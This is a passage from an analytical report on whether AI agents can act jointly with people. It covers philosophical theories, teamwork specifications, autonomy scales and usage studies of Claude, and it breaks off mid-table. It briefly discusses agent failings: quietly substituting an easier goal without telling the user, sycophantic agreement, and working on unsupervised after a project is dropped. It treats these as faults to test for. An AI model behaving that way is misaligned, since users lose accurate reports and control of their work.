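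According to Gilbert, what is missing is a joint commitment. Two people create one by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together, and it binds both at the same moment. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, defines a shared goal as one that the partners are jointly committed to endorse "as a body", meaning that between them they should act as a single holder of that goal would. They act together when each acts in light of this commitment, in order to promote the goal. Two consequences matter here:

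- **Standing:** each partner has the authority to demand that the other do their part, and to rebuke them if they don't. This isn't a moral right. Two burglars can have it against each other, although neither should use it.
- **Concurrence:** neither partner can end the commitment alone, unless they understood from the beginning that either could.

Suppose the officer deletes the whole cycling project in week five without a word. If the two had a joint commitment, the agent was entitled to demand an explanation. Most people would probably say that the officer owed an explanation to the cyclists and the city, but not to the agent. If the agent silently dropped the chapter on accidents after dark, the officer might well protest, "We agreed to keep it." But people complain about faulty products too, so the protest doesn't show that the agent had an obligation.

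An AI agent can produce the words of a rebuke, and one workplace agent did privately reproach a team lead, but this doesn't show that it had the standing to do so. In Gilbert's example of José and Marta walking to the bank, a bystander could use the same words as Marta to tell José to keep walking, but only Marta has the authority to demand it.

In another respect, Gilbert's account is easier for a machine to satisfy than Bratman's. José and Marta can be walking to the bank together even if each secretly hopes they won't get there, because the goal belongs to their commitment and not to either of them. An agent with no goals of its own could therefore be a partner, provided it could be bound by a commitment.

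Bratman accepts that partners usually have obligations to each other, but thinks these are ordinary moral obligations that arise from promises or from letting someone rely on you. In his example, two admirers of Ayn Rand sing a duet after each has announced "no obligations". They still sing together, and if one of them stops, the other may be surprised but has no grounds for complaint. Bratman credits Daniel Markovits with noticing the resemblance to "employment at will", under which either side can end the job at any time.

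Between humans, this disagreement rarely changes the verdict in realistic cases, because people who work together for six weeks nearly always acquire some obligations to each other. It is doubtful whether a person and an AI agent can have such obligations. Their absence doesn't matter much if Bratman is right, but if Gilbert is right, the officer and the agent aren't acting together until each can owe the other something.

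### Intentions in the "we" form

Searle (2010) argues in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, that collective intentions cannot be built out of individual ones. He treats "we intend to do this" as being as basic as "I intend to do this", and holds that no set of statements about what each person intends is equivalent to it. When two people make a sauce together, one of them may only be stirring, but she intends her stirring as her part of what "we" are doing.

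These we-intentions are still in individual heads, and Searle accepts that someone could have one and be wrong about whether a partner exists. The officer could therefore sincerely we-intend to write the report even if the agent intends nothing. Users who say "we" may likewise be reporting a real we-intention of their own, but this doesn't establish anything about the machine.

Searle's view of the agent follows from his 1980 "Chinese room" argument. A person who knows no Chinese could give good answers to questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding or intention, whatever its output. If he is right, no objection the agent raises, however apt, could show that it we-intends anything.

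Bratman and Gilbert share an objection to Searle's account. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, his reply to Gilbert, Bratman writes that we-intentions leave out the practical relations between the partners. Two people could each have the right attitude without depending on or adjusting to each other. Searle's account therefore seems a poor guide to co-agency, since mutual adjustment is a large part of what distinguishes co-agency.

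### Less demanding accounts

Young children build towers and carry things together before they can reason about what other people intend them to intend. Stephen Butterfill uses this as an objection to Bratman. Some psychologists think children come to understand minds partly through joint action, which can't be right if joint action already requires a sophisticated understanding of minds.

On Butterfill's simpler alternative, several agents have a shared goal if all their actions are directed to one outcome, each expects the others to act towards it, and each expects the outcome to result from what they all do. This doesn't require any agent to have intentions about another's intentions.

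Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), in *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, design a sequence of creatures, starting from minimal social skills. Each creature can survive and has some capacity that its predecessors lacked. The later ones can act together with a purpose, coordinate flexibly, communicate cooperatively and deceive competitors. This approach lets us ask which capacities for joint action an agent has, whereas a yes-or-no test would hide the differences. *Cooperation* argues that people can cooperate without sharing an intention, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

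The agent in the cycling case meets Butterfill's conditions if "expecting" means something like planning around the officer's contribution. The overnight grant agent probably meets them too. Its work and the ecologist's are both directed to a finished application, and each can expect the other to contribute, since the ecologist will check and submit the draft. The minimal account can therefore classify delegation as joint action. That may be the right result, but then we can't infer who shaped the goal from the fact that an action is joint in this sense.

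### Specifications for a machine partner

Around 1990, AI researchers began turning ideas like these into specifications that a program could satisfy. Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) defines a joint goal in terms of what the partners believe and want. Leaving out the logic, two partners have one when:

- They mutually believe that the goal hasn't been achieved yet. (Each believes it, each believes that the other does, and so on.)
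- They mutually know that both want it achieved.
- Each stays committed until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, is impossible, or no longer matters because the reason for it has gone.

The third condition creates a duty to tell the other partner. Suppose one partner privately discovers that the goal is impossible. That partner may stop trying, since continuing would be pointless. But the other partner doesn't know yet, so they don't *mutually* believe that the goal is impossible, and the commitment isn't over. It leaves the first partner with a new goal of making sure the other knows.

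Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes what can go wrong without such a rule. In a battlefield simulation, the commander of a company of computer-controlled helicopters recognised that the mission was complete and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Each helicopter had its own instructions, but none required it to tell the others that the mission was complete.

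In the cycling case, suppose the agent discovers that the police have lost one district's records for a whole year, which makes the three-year comparison the officer wanted impossible. An agent that compares two years instead without telling the officer may still produce a good chapter, but it has failed as a partner in Cohen and Levesque's sense. A footnote in the methods section isn't enough unless the agent has reason to think the officer has read it.

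A second theory, SharedPlans, deals with how partners fill in a plan. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed it, and Grosz later developed it with Sarit Kraus. The theory builds on Martha Pollack's description of one agent's plan. In that description, the agent believes that certain steps, called the "recipe", will achieve the goal. It also believes it can do each step, intends to do each one, and intends to reach the goal by doing them.

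When two partners share a task, neither intends to do every step. Grosz and Kraus therefore distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. The agent intends to analyse the records and intends that the officer's interviews succeed. The second intention should keep the agent from scheduling anything that conflicts with the interviews and lead it to help if they run into trouble, but it doesn't commit the agent to conducting them. The partners also don't need a complete recipe when they start, as long as they are committed to completing it together.

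Taken together, the two theories require a system to:

- keep track of the goal, the agreed steps and the steps still undecided;
- know who is responsible for each step, and whether they can do it;
- avoid actions that would interfere with the partner's steps, and help if one is at risk;
- settle open parts of the plan with the partner;
- tell the partner if the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters.

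A language-model agent with a notes file can do all of this. But an engineer can write the duty to tell into a conventional program as a rule, so that the program always sends the message, whereas a language model only has a tendency to send it, which depends on its training and current context. Its behaviour in easy cases is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when telling the officer would be awkward or delay the work.

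The theories also don't answer the philosophical question. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of goals and beliefs, so a system satisfies their definition only if it has both. Naming a variable "goal" doesn't settle whether the system has one.

### Does the agent have intentions?

One argument holds that an AI agent cannot act jointly with a person because joint action requires each partner to have intentions, having intentions requires a mind that understands what it intends, and an AI agent has no such mind.

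Functionalists reject the second premise. They define mental states by what they do, so any state that does the job of an intention is an intention. Bratman's theory is open to this reply because it characterises intentions by their roles and by norms such as consistency, although he is describing human planners. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a similar account of agency in general. They list seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all these without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of them to a small degree. Chai and Railton also point to companies, which pursue goals, follow or break norms and answer for misconduct without having a unified mind.

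This supports the claim that the report-writing agent is an agent, but joint action requires more than agency. Chai and Railton treat joint planning as a further capacity of more sophisticated agents, beyond the seven basic ones. They also hold that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and that a chatbot's "supportiveness" is a shallow simulation.

Luciano Floridi accepts the third premise and argues that it doesn't matter for agency. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) describes language models as a new kind of agent that can act successfully without any understanding. For Floridi, something can be an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without direct prompting, and can adapt its behavior. This coherently describes the agent in the cycling case, but it can't establish joint action in Bratman's or Searle's sense, because both accounts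 require intentions, which Floridi argues agency doesn't need.

The functionalist reply also has to be checked against how particular agents behave. An agent that intends to do something doesn't readily reconsider it without new information. If the agent defends the chapter on accidents after dark but gives it up as soon as the officer asks "Are you sure?", it had no state that functioned as an intention. A partner that agrees with everything has no plans of its own to fit together with anyone else's. Chai and Railton recall that OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT after a change intended to make it more agreeable left it sycophantic and less useful.

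### Assigned goals and one-sided exits

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that people and machines are not collaborators, however well the machine performs. Collaborators, in their view, have similar status, meaning they are capable of comparable kinds of intentional action and responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goals, they say, but a human always chooses those goals.

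Having its goals assigned doesn't seem enough, on its own, to rule an AI agent out of joint action. A junior analyst whose manager assigns the cycling report can still write it together with the officer. Bratman allows partners to have different reasons, as when one person helps paint a house because of the colour and the other because of the mildew. A manager's instruction could be another such reason. Chai and Railton agree that humans mostly set the goals of current AI agents, but they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this.

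But the analyst also accepted the job, has a life outside it, and could refuse work or resign. Claude has a more limited freedom: it may refuse unethical work, though Anthropic grants that permission. The comparison with an employee is therefore a better reply to the premise about goals than to the premise about status.

Evans and colleagues also raise the more practical concern that the human who chose the agent's ends may not be the user. If the city had configured the agent to keep reports short, the agent's objection to a long chapter would be the city's preference, presented to the officer as a partner's opinion.

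Another argument is that neither partner can end a joint action alone, and the officer can leave at any moment, so this isn't joint action. The first premise is too strong even for Gilbert, who describes Patty meeting Fred and walking with him for as long as it suits them both. Patty can stop whenever she likes without wronging Fred, because they both understood this from the start. Users and agents could have a similar understanding. Bratman doesn't need the premise, since his Ayn Rand singers act jointly even though each may leave freely.

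The officer has a greater power that neither Patty nor an employer has. The officer can delete the line in the notes file saying that they agreed to keep the chapter, and the next day the agent will work as if they had agreed to drop it. An employer can dismiss an analyst but can't edit the analyst's memory of what they decided together. For Gilbert, partners have standing because they are co-authors of their commitment, and it is hard to see how the agent is a co-author of something that the officer can rewrite. Bratman's account has a related difficulty. Usually, I can count on you to keep your intention because you know that I have mine, and you remain in control of yours. Bratman sets aside cases in which one person controls what the other does, and an editable agent looks like one of them. A product could reduce this problem by keeping a record of the agreed plan that neither side can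 change without the other noticing.

In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) objects mainly to the word "collaboration". Sarkar argues that calling an AI system a collaborator credits it with work done by people, including poorly paid workers in the Global South, and hides an often exploitative relationship between the companies that make AI and everyone else. Sarkar prefers to call AI a tool or an instrument. Evans and colleagues similarly note that employers will own most people's AI "co-workers", which makes these systems an extension of capital, not labour.

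This is a good reason to distrust the word in an advertisement, but the behaviour may still be present, because a word can be both flattering and accurate. Calling the agent a tool can also mislead, because it makes it easy to overlook that the agent has changed the purpose of the report.

### Giving and asking for reasons

One could also defend human-AI partnership by arguing that two parties are partners because of how they treat each other, not what they are made of. *Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, also starts from relationships but reaches the opposite conclusion. It draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. People can normally answer without observing themselves, using what Anscombe called practical knowledge.

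Zhang and Varshney's example is a man drawing a robot. He can explain every line he draws himself. If an AI system shades the robot's arm and somebody asks why it looks like that, he may only be able to say that the AI did it that way. Working with other people can reduce practical knowledge too. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's whole plan. But the sailor can pass the question on to someone who does, which Zhang and Varshney, following Ben Laurence, call epistemic deferment. They then argue:

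1. Sharing agency means being able to defer to a partner for reasons that you can't give yourself.
2. A partner can fill this role only by taking part in mutual reason-giving, in which each recognises the other as a conscious subject.
3. AI systems aren't conscious and only simulate giving reasons.
4. So people can't share agency with AI systems, and relying on them can weaken people's own agency.

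The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The officer could ask the agent why chapter three leaves out minor injuries, get an answer, check it against the records and dispute it. This does much of what deferring to a human analyst would do. Zhang and Varshney would call it a simulation, but they leave whether AI could ever be a real "other" as a question for future research. Their claim that AI-assisted tasks "remain static" fits poorly with agents such as CLEO, which revised its plans when designers edited the page.

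Their concern about practical knowledge doesn't depend on consciousness, though. If nobody can say why the report leaves out minor injuries, part of the report has no intentional author on Anscombe's account. This could happen whether the agent is a partner or a tool. A researcher could test for it by asking the officer to explain twenty choices in the report without consulting the agent, and doing the same with officers who worked with a human analyst.

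### What an observer could check

Several conditions from these accounts predict what a partner will do when something goes wrong. An observer can therefore stage the problem and watch.

| Condition | What to stage | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment to the whole task (Bratman, SharedPlans) | The person's part falls behind | The agent notices, finishes its own part and stops |
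| Plans that fit together (Bratman, SharedPlans) | The person changes something the agent's work depends on | The agent continues from the old version |
| Stable intention (Bratman) | The person questions the plan but gives no new reason | The agent abandons the plan at once |
| Interdependence (Bratman) | The person drops the project but leaves the agent running | The agent works on for weeks without asking |
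| Duty to tell (Cohen and Levesque) | The goal becomes impossible in a way only the agent can see | The agent quietly substitutes an easier goal |

The person can fail these tests too. An officer who rewrites the outline on Thursday and lets the agent keep working from Wednesday's version isn't acting as a partner, however capable the agent is. Testing only the agent would miss this failure.

An agent that passed all these tests would satisfy the minimal account and give functionalists a fairly strong case that it meets Bratman's conditions too. On Searle's view, passing would show nothing about the agent's intentions, because a program could pass every test without having any. Nobody can observe another human's intentions directly either, but inferring them is safer because people have similar bodies and upbringings. Chai and Railton point out, however, that researchers can probe the inside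 of a neural network in ways that aren't possible with a person. This might reveal whether a stored plan guides what the agent does or whether the agent only mentions it. It wouldn't reveal whether the agent is conscious, because there is no agreed account of what to look for.

There is a different reason why Gilbert's condition cannot be tested. An observer can record whether the agent demands an explanation and whether the officer apologises, but no measurement of the agent's behaviour or internals can show whether it was *entitled* to the explanation, because that depends on what people owe to such systems.

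## Do scales of autonomy and human agency capture the difference?

Testing an agent by staging problems for it is slow, and each test covers only one human-AI pair. For a quicker description, people usually rate an arrangement on a numbered scale. The best-known scale, for cars, runs from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could, though its passenger still chooses the destination.

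Most scales for AI agents measure how much the person still has to do, so they can miss changes in how much the agent influences the goal.

### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could control remote vehicles that search for and recover objects underwater. Their ten levels of automation, roughly as later researchers worded them in 2000, are:

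1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if they ask.
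9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 are about who comes up with the options, 5 and 6 are about whether the person can stop an action, and 7 to 9 are about what the person finds out afterwards. None of them covers who decided to send the vehicle down, because there was little reason to ask that about a mechanical arm.

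Shneiderman (2020) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could then have a different level at each stage. The refined scale is an improvement because choosing an action can include some planning decisions, but it still has no stage for choosing the goal.

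### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present a scale for current agents based on what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests help, while the user plans | Approve or request every action |
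| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Give feedback and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a risky step | Approve or reject those steps |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

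*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations classify the risk of the agents they build, already uses all five levels of the scale and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from an agent's capability. They illustrate this with an imagined agent that has the same tools at every level of autonomy. A user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan, gives it the reports to read and does the data analysis. At L4, the agent picks the datasets itself and asks the user only for things like a password or approval of its proposed report format. At L5, the agent also writes and revises its own research questions, and the user has no way to give input.

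An agent makes more planning decisions at the higher levels. But the request is the same at every level, so the example varies almost everything except the overall goal. The definition of a user also settles who starts the work, because a user is whoever makes the initial request. L5, the top of the scale, isn't co-agency either, because the person has no way to respond to the agent, so the agent can't adjust to them.

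Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. If it doesn't, a user gives it approvals, then feedback, then more active help, until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level.

I think this procedure makes the autonomy rating depend on capability again. An agent built to consult the user constantly would be rated L5 if it could still finish when nobody answered. The test tasks also come with a goal and a standard for success, so an agent that pointed out a more useful task would get no credit for it and might fail.

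An older scale, proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023, does mention goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares it with several others. At level 3 of the Morris scale, AI is a "collaborator", and a person and an AI work as equals, coordinating goals and tasks interactively. This is the closest any of these scales comes to the working definition of co-agency, although coordinating goals could mean either shaping them together or just keeping each other informed. The label "consultant" refers to the AI at Morris and colleagues' level 2, where it acts only when a person calls on it, but to the user at Feng and colleagues' L3, where the agent leads.

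### What a task needs from a person

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, start from the human side. Their Human Agency Scale rates how much human involvement a task needs, so its numbers run in the opposite direction to the autonomy levels:

- **H1:** The AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
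- **H3:** The agent and the person form an equal partnership and do better than either would alone.
- **H4:** The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** The agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

They used the scale in a survey of 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025. The workers came from 104 occupations and rated tasks from their own jobs, such as, for a credit analyst, studying financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. The 844 tasks came from a US Department of Labor database, and all could be done on a computer and were done fairly often. In parallel, 52 AI researchers and practitioners judged which level was feasible with the AI of the time, with at least two rating each task.

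| Result | Share or number |
| --- | --- |
| Occupations where H3 was the workers' most common level | 47 of 104 |
| Occupations where H1 was the experts' most common level | 16 of 104 |
| Tasks where workers and experts chose the same level | 26.9% |
| Tasks where workers chose a level with more human involvement | 47.5% |
| Tasks where experts did (the remainder) | 25.6% |

The experts' H1 occupations included computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5.

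Shao and colleagues conclude that workers in many fields would prefer a balanced partnership with AI. Their survey supports this only weakly, because they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and someone can think a task needs a lot of collaboration while wishing it didn't. The possible reasons listed in a follow-up question included wanting to control high-stakes decisions, but also specialist knowledge and the need to check quality. The answers therefore probably mix what workers wanted with what they thought AI could do. The gap between workers' and experts' answers is also hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect workers knowing less about AI, or experts knowing less about the jobs.

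H3 also appeared on the form as "Moderate Collaboration Needed", the middle of five options. The workers could see the definitions of H1 to H5, but people who are unsure tend to pick the middle option.

When workers in the survey described aloud how they imagined using AI, their answers sounded less like partnership. About 23 percent described an AI with a specific role, such as flagging problems in reports on the quality of DNA sequencing data. Another 23 percent wanted a supportive assistant for some or all of their work, and 16.5 percent mentioned automating parts of their work outright. These are mostly assistive roles or delegation. The survey is decent evidence that many workers expect to stay involved in their tasks, but it provides little evidence of whether they want an AI to help decide what those tasks are for.

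The individual ratings are also fairly noisy. Each task received an average of at most about eight worker ratings, and the survey team assigned it a single level by majority vote. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They were judging early-2025 AI, so they would probably choose lower levels for many tasks today.

### The trouble with H3

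The other four levels describe how much the agent needs a person. H3 combines a role, equal partnership, with a result, synergy, which means that the pair outperforms either party alone. But either can occur without the other. Two equal partners can produce a worse report than either would have written alone, and no level describes that case. A person with a spreadsheet usually outperforms either one alone, but the spreadsheet isn't an equal partner.

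A task can also fit two levels at once. In the cycling report from the previous section, the agent can't interview cyclists, so the task needs human input and fits H4. If the officer and the agent also worked as equals and wrote a better report than either could have alone, the task also fits H3.

The levels have also changed meaning between studies. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 249,834 conversations and changed H4 to "human leads, AI assists", which describes who is in charge rather than what the task requires.

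### Categories that mix who starts with how they work

The review of co-creative systems discussed in the opening section has a similar problem. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi label their five groups of systems passive, reactive, semi-active, proactive and co-operative. The first four labels describe what gets the AI to act, but "co-operative" describes how the AI and the person work together, so a system can be co-operative and also fit one of the other groups. For example, the review cites the same research, on AI tools that help designers anticipate harms, to illustrate both co-operative and proactive systems.

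The definitions also change within the review. Its summary describes semi-active systems as starting actions under specific conditions, but its fuller description has them supporting users on request, for example by translating code. It first describes passive systems as acting only when a user directly invokes them, and later as subtly influencing how people work with each other. I would therefore be careful about using the group sizes to estimate how many systems take the initiative. The count of 9 proactive systems may be too low, because some of the 33 co-operative ones may take the initiative too.

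Zhang, Wang and Yi also describe three separate dimensions, which are more useful here: who holds the main authority to decide, whether that authority is fixed or shifts during the work, and whether it covers broad goals or fine details. The last dimension is close to what this report calls decision scope. It distinguishes an AI that chooses the wording of a paragraph from one that helps choose the subject of the book, even if both act without being asked.

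### Can both sides gain?

On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman calls this one-dimensional view "mind-limiting" and replaces it with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so a designer can aim for a high level of both.

Shneiderman's example is a device that gives pain medication to a hospital patient:

| | Low automation | High automation |
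| --- | --- | --- |
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents doses too close together | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the device uses sensors and patient data to choose a safe dose |
| **Low human control** | A drip gives a fixed amount | The device chooses the doses without the patient |

High human control isn't always best, since an airbag must deploy before a person could approve it. Excessive automation and excessive human control each have their own dangers. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*'s main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers didn't describe an automated flight-control system in the manual or train pilots to override it. A later introduction to the approach, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), likewise treats over-automation and over-control as separate kinds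 of failure.

Two axes fit the grant example better than a single line from human control to computer control, which cannot show an increase on both sides. The overnight delegate left the ecologist with almost nothing to decide after the first evening. The co-agent influenced the application more than the delegate did, and the ecologist also made more decisions.

However, the control axis doesn't separate control over the goal from control over the details. No matter how automated the pain device is, its purpose is still to relieve pain. The omission is deliberate, because Shneiderman wants machines to remain instruments: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners".

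The term "co-active partners" in that sentence refers to *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which proposes a method for designing robots that work with people. The designer maps who depends on whom for each part of the job, rather than giving the whole system a level. A dependency is "hard" if one party can't do its part without the other, and "soft" if it could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft dependencies often separate a great team from a good one.

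They use the example of a blind person and a guide dog to illustrate how two parties can depend on each other. The person depends on the dog to navigate, and the dog depends on the person to know where they are going. In this report's terms, the dog makes many execution decisions but has no say in the destination.

To apply the method, a designer lists the subtasks and rates who could perform each one and who could support them. The designer then swaps the roles and rates them again. For the ecologist's application, part of the result might look like this:

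| Subtask | If the ecologist does it, the agent can... | If the agent does it, the ecologist can... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find earlier surveys | Make it much faster | Point out unpublished ones |
| Price the equipment | Make it faster | Catch mistakes |
| Get access to the riverbanks | Draft the letters | Supply what the agent lacks, by meeting the landowners |
| Check whether six rivers support a national estimate | Catch a statistical error | Catch an ecological one |
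| Decide what the survey is for | Point out reviewers' doubts and other funders | Supply what the agent lacks, by saying which questions matter |

The last row shows influence on the goal. Johnson and colleagues also require that each party can observe, predict and direct the other. Directing includes suggestions and warnings as well as orders, and they say negotiating over goals could count as directing each other. Their approach can therefore include an agent that changes a person's mind about what to do.

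It has two limits as a test for co-agency. The designer starts from an existing breakdown of the task, so the last row is there only if somebody thinks to add it. The table also records what each party *could* contribute, so an agent that could question the goal but never does would get the same table as one that questions it every day.

### One application on every scale

The opening section described a tool, an assistant, a delegate and a co-agent that each helped with the same grant application. The table below places them on each scale. I assume the co-agent also writes the draft overnight after the ecologist settles on six rivers. The placements are my own judgments, and some are debatable.

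| Scale | Tool | Assistant | Delegate | Co-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 | 4 | 7 or 8 | 4 or 5 for its proposals, 7 or 8 for the drafting |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L1 | L4 | L2 or L3 while planning, L4 while drafting |
| Human Agency Scale, rating the task | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |
| Human Agency Scale, rating how the work went | H5 | H4 | H2 | H3, if the pair did better than either alone |
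| Zhang, Wang and Yi's patterns | Passive | Passive or reactive | Passive | Proactive or co-operative |
| Shneiderman: automation | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Shneiderman: human control | High | High | High over the goal, low overnight | High over the goal, low overnight |
| Coactive design: can the agent help decide what the survey is for? | No | No | No | Yes |

As used in its 2025 survey, the Human Agency Scale rates tasks, so it can't distinguish between any of the four arrangements, which are all ways of doing the same task. On both Sheridan and Verplank's levels and Feng and colleagues' levels, the delegate and the co-agent get the same rating during drafting. Their ratings differ only during planning, when the co-agent talks with the ecologist more than the delegate does.

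A fairer test compares two agents that have the same amount of contact with the ecologist. Each works through the night and sends five messages. The first asks about the sampling kit, the page limit, a password, the font and the order of the sections. The second asks five questions like whether the third year is worth the money and whether a different funder would be a better match, and it redesigns the survey around the answers. Both agents do most of the work and consult the user along the way, so both are L3. They also act on their own for equally long and leave the ecologist equally free to say no. But only the second agent is shaping the goal. To tell them apart, a scale has to record what the messages were about, as the last row of the coactive table and Zhang, Wang and Yi's dimension of goals and details would allow.

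This matters if organisations set their controls by autonomy level, as the TrustX framework recommends. An L4 agent that fills in forms all night would face stricter controls than an L2 agent that persuades a department to change its research programme. That makes sense if the worry is an agent deleting files unsupervised, but if the worry is who sets the department's direction, the L2 agent should face the stricter controls.

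## What do records of real use show about who decides?

Records of real work can show what an agent's messages were about, which most of the scales ignore. In 2026, Anthropic published three analyses of its own records and supplied the data for a fourth by researchers at Stanford. Anthropic also interviewed people at 58 companies that use its models. This evidence mostly suggests that people set the goals and do most of the planning, while the AI carries out the work. In coding sessions, though, Claude makes about 30 percent of the planning decisions.

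The evidence has two weaknesses. All of it comes from one company's products, customers or staff, and nobody designed the measurements to detect co-agency.

### Who leads in ordinary chats?

Shao and colleagues analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, from April 25 to May 9, 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. A language model answered their questions about each one inside Clio, Anthropic's analysis tool, and the researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations.

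The Human Agency Scale runs from an AI working alone (H1) to continuous human involvement (H5). In 72 percent of the conversations rated on this scale, the person led and the AI assisted. In 18.2 percent, the person left all or nearly all of the work to the AI. Equal partnership and continuous human involvement together made up less than 10 percent.

The balance depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Conversations that left all or nearly all of the work to the AI |
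| --- | --- |
| Creating a slide deck | 58.7% |
| Converting a document to another format | 53.3% |
| Creating a spreadsheet | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

For slides and spreadsheets, the person's main contribution is the first prompt, and mistakes are easy to catch. The low figures are harder to interpret. Someone with a broken printer has to press the buttons and report what happens, so the AI can't do much alone. But the AI may still choose every step, while the person carries it out.

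The instructions to the classifier (the language model that assigned the labels) make this confusion likely. The largest category was called "human leads, AI assists", but it was defined as the AI needing human input to complete the task. A printer repair fits that definition whoever is leading. In some of the 72 percent, then, the person may have supplied information while the AI made the decisions.

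People also handled the same kind of task in different ways. One person might give a topic and accept the finished slides, while another dictates the argument of every slide. Shao and colleagues conclude that the task alone doesn't determine how much control people keep, because users still choose how much to decide themselves. This is plausible, though some of the variation could come from classifier errors or from very different jobs sharing a label like "spreadsheet creation".

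The researchers also sorted tasks by how much harm a mistake could do, from private notes to legal filings. Conversations about the highest-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about the lowest-stakes ones (12.4 turns against 6.5). Users took the AI's output unchanged in 21 percent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13 percent of the highest-stakes ones.

People substantially reworked the AI's output in 46 percent of the lowest-stakes conversations and in 60 percent of those one step below the top, which included delicate emails to clients. For the highest-stakes tasks, the share fell to 52 percent, while the share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 percent. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight could weaken where it matters most. A more reassuring explanation is that someone who isn't a lawyer may be right to ask what a contract clause means instead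 of rewriting it. But that person is still relying on the AI's judgment about what the clause should do.

How people phrased their requests also makes "human-led" look less clear-cut. Most gave fairly vague, high-level goals, and in 41 percent of conversations they asked for the whole result at once. Someone who asks for "a marketing plan for my bakery" starts the work and can reject the result, but the AI will probably choose which customers to pursue, how to divide the budget and what would count as success. The Human Agency Scale doesn't record who made these planning decisions.

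We also don't know how accurate the labels are. For each question, the team labelled ten public chatbot conversations by hand and compared its labels with the model's. The labels matched 56 percent of the time at first, and the team rewrote the instructions until all ten matched. Because the team tuned the instructions on those conversations, the final 100 percent doesn't measure accuracy on new ones. Even ten out of ten on new conversations would be fairly weak evidence, since a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about 6 percent of the time (0.75 to the power of 10). The team's next check covered 10,000 conversations, but it tested only whether the labels varied enough to be informative.

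The sample also left out Anthropic's agentic products, including Claude Code. It therefore mainly describes the assistive role, in a product where the AI normally only replies to messages.

### Classifying decisions in coding sessions

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code gets closer to the issue because it separates what to do from how to do it. Its roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people. The decision classifier works in four steps:

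1. A language model reads a session and lists every meaningful decision in it.
2. It labels each one as a planning decision or an execution decision.
3. It attributes each decision either to the user or to Claude.
4. The session then gets two numbers, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

Suppose the treasurer of a charity asks Claude Code for a web page that shows donations. The classifier's list might look like this:

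| Decision | Type | Made by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the donations by month | Planning | Treasurer |
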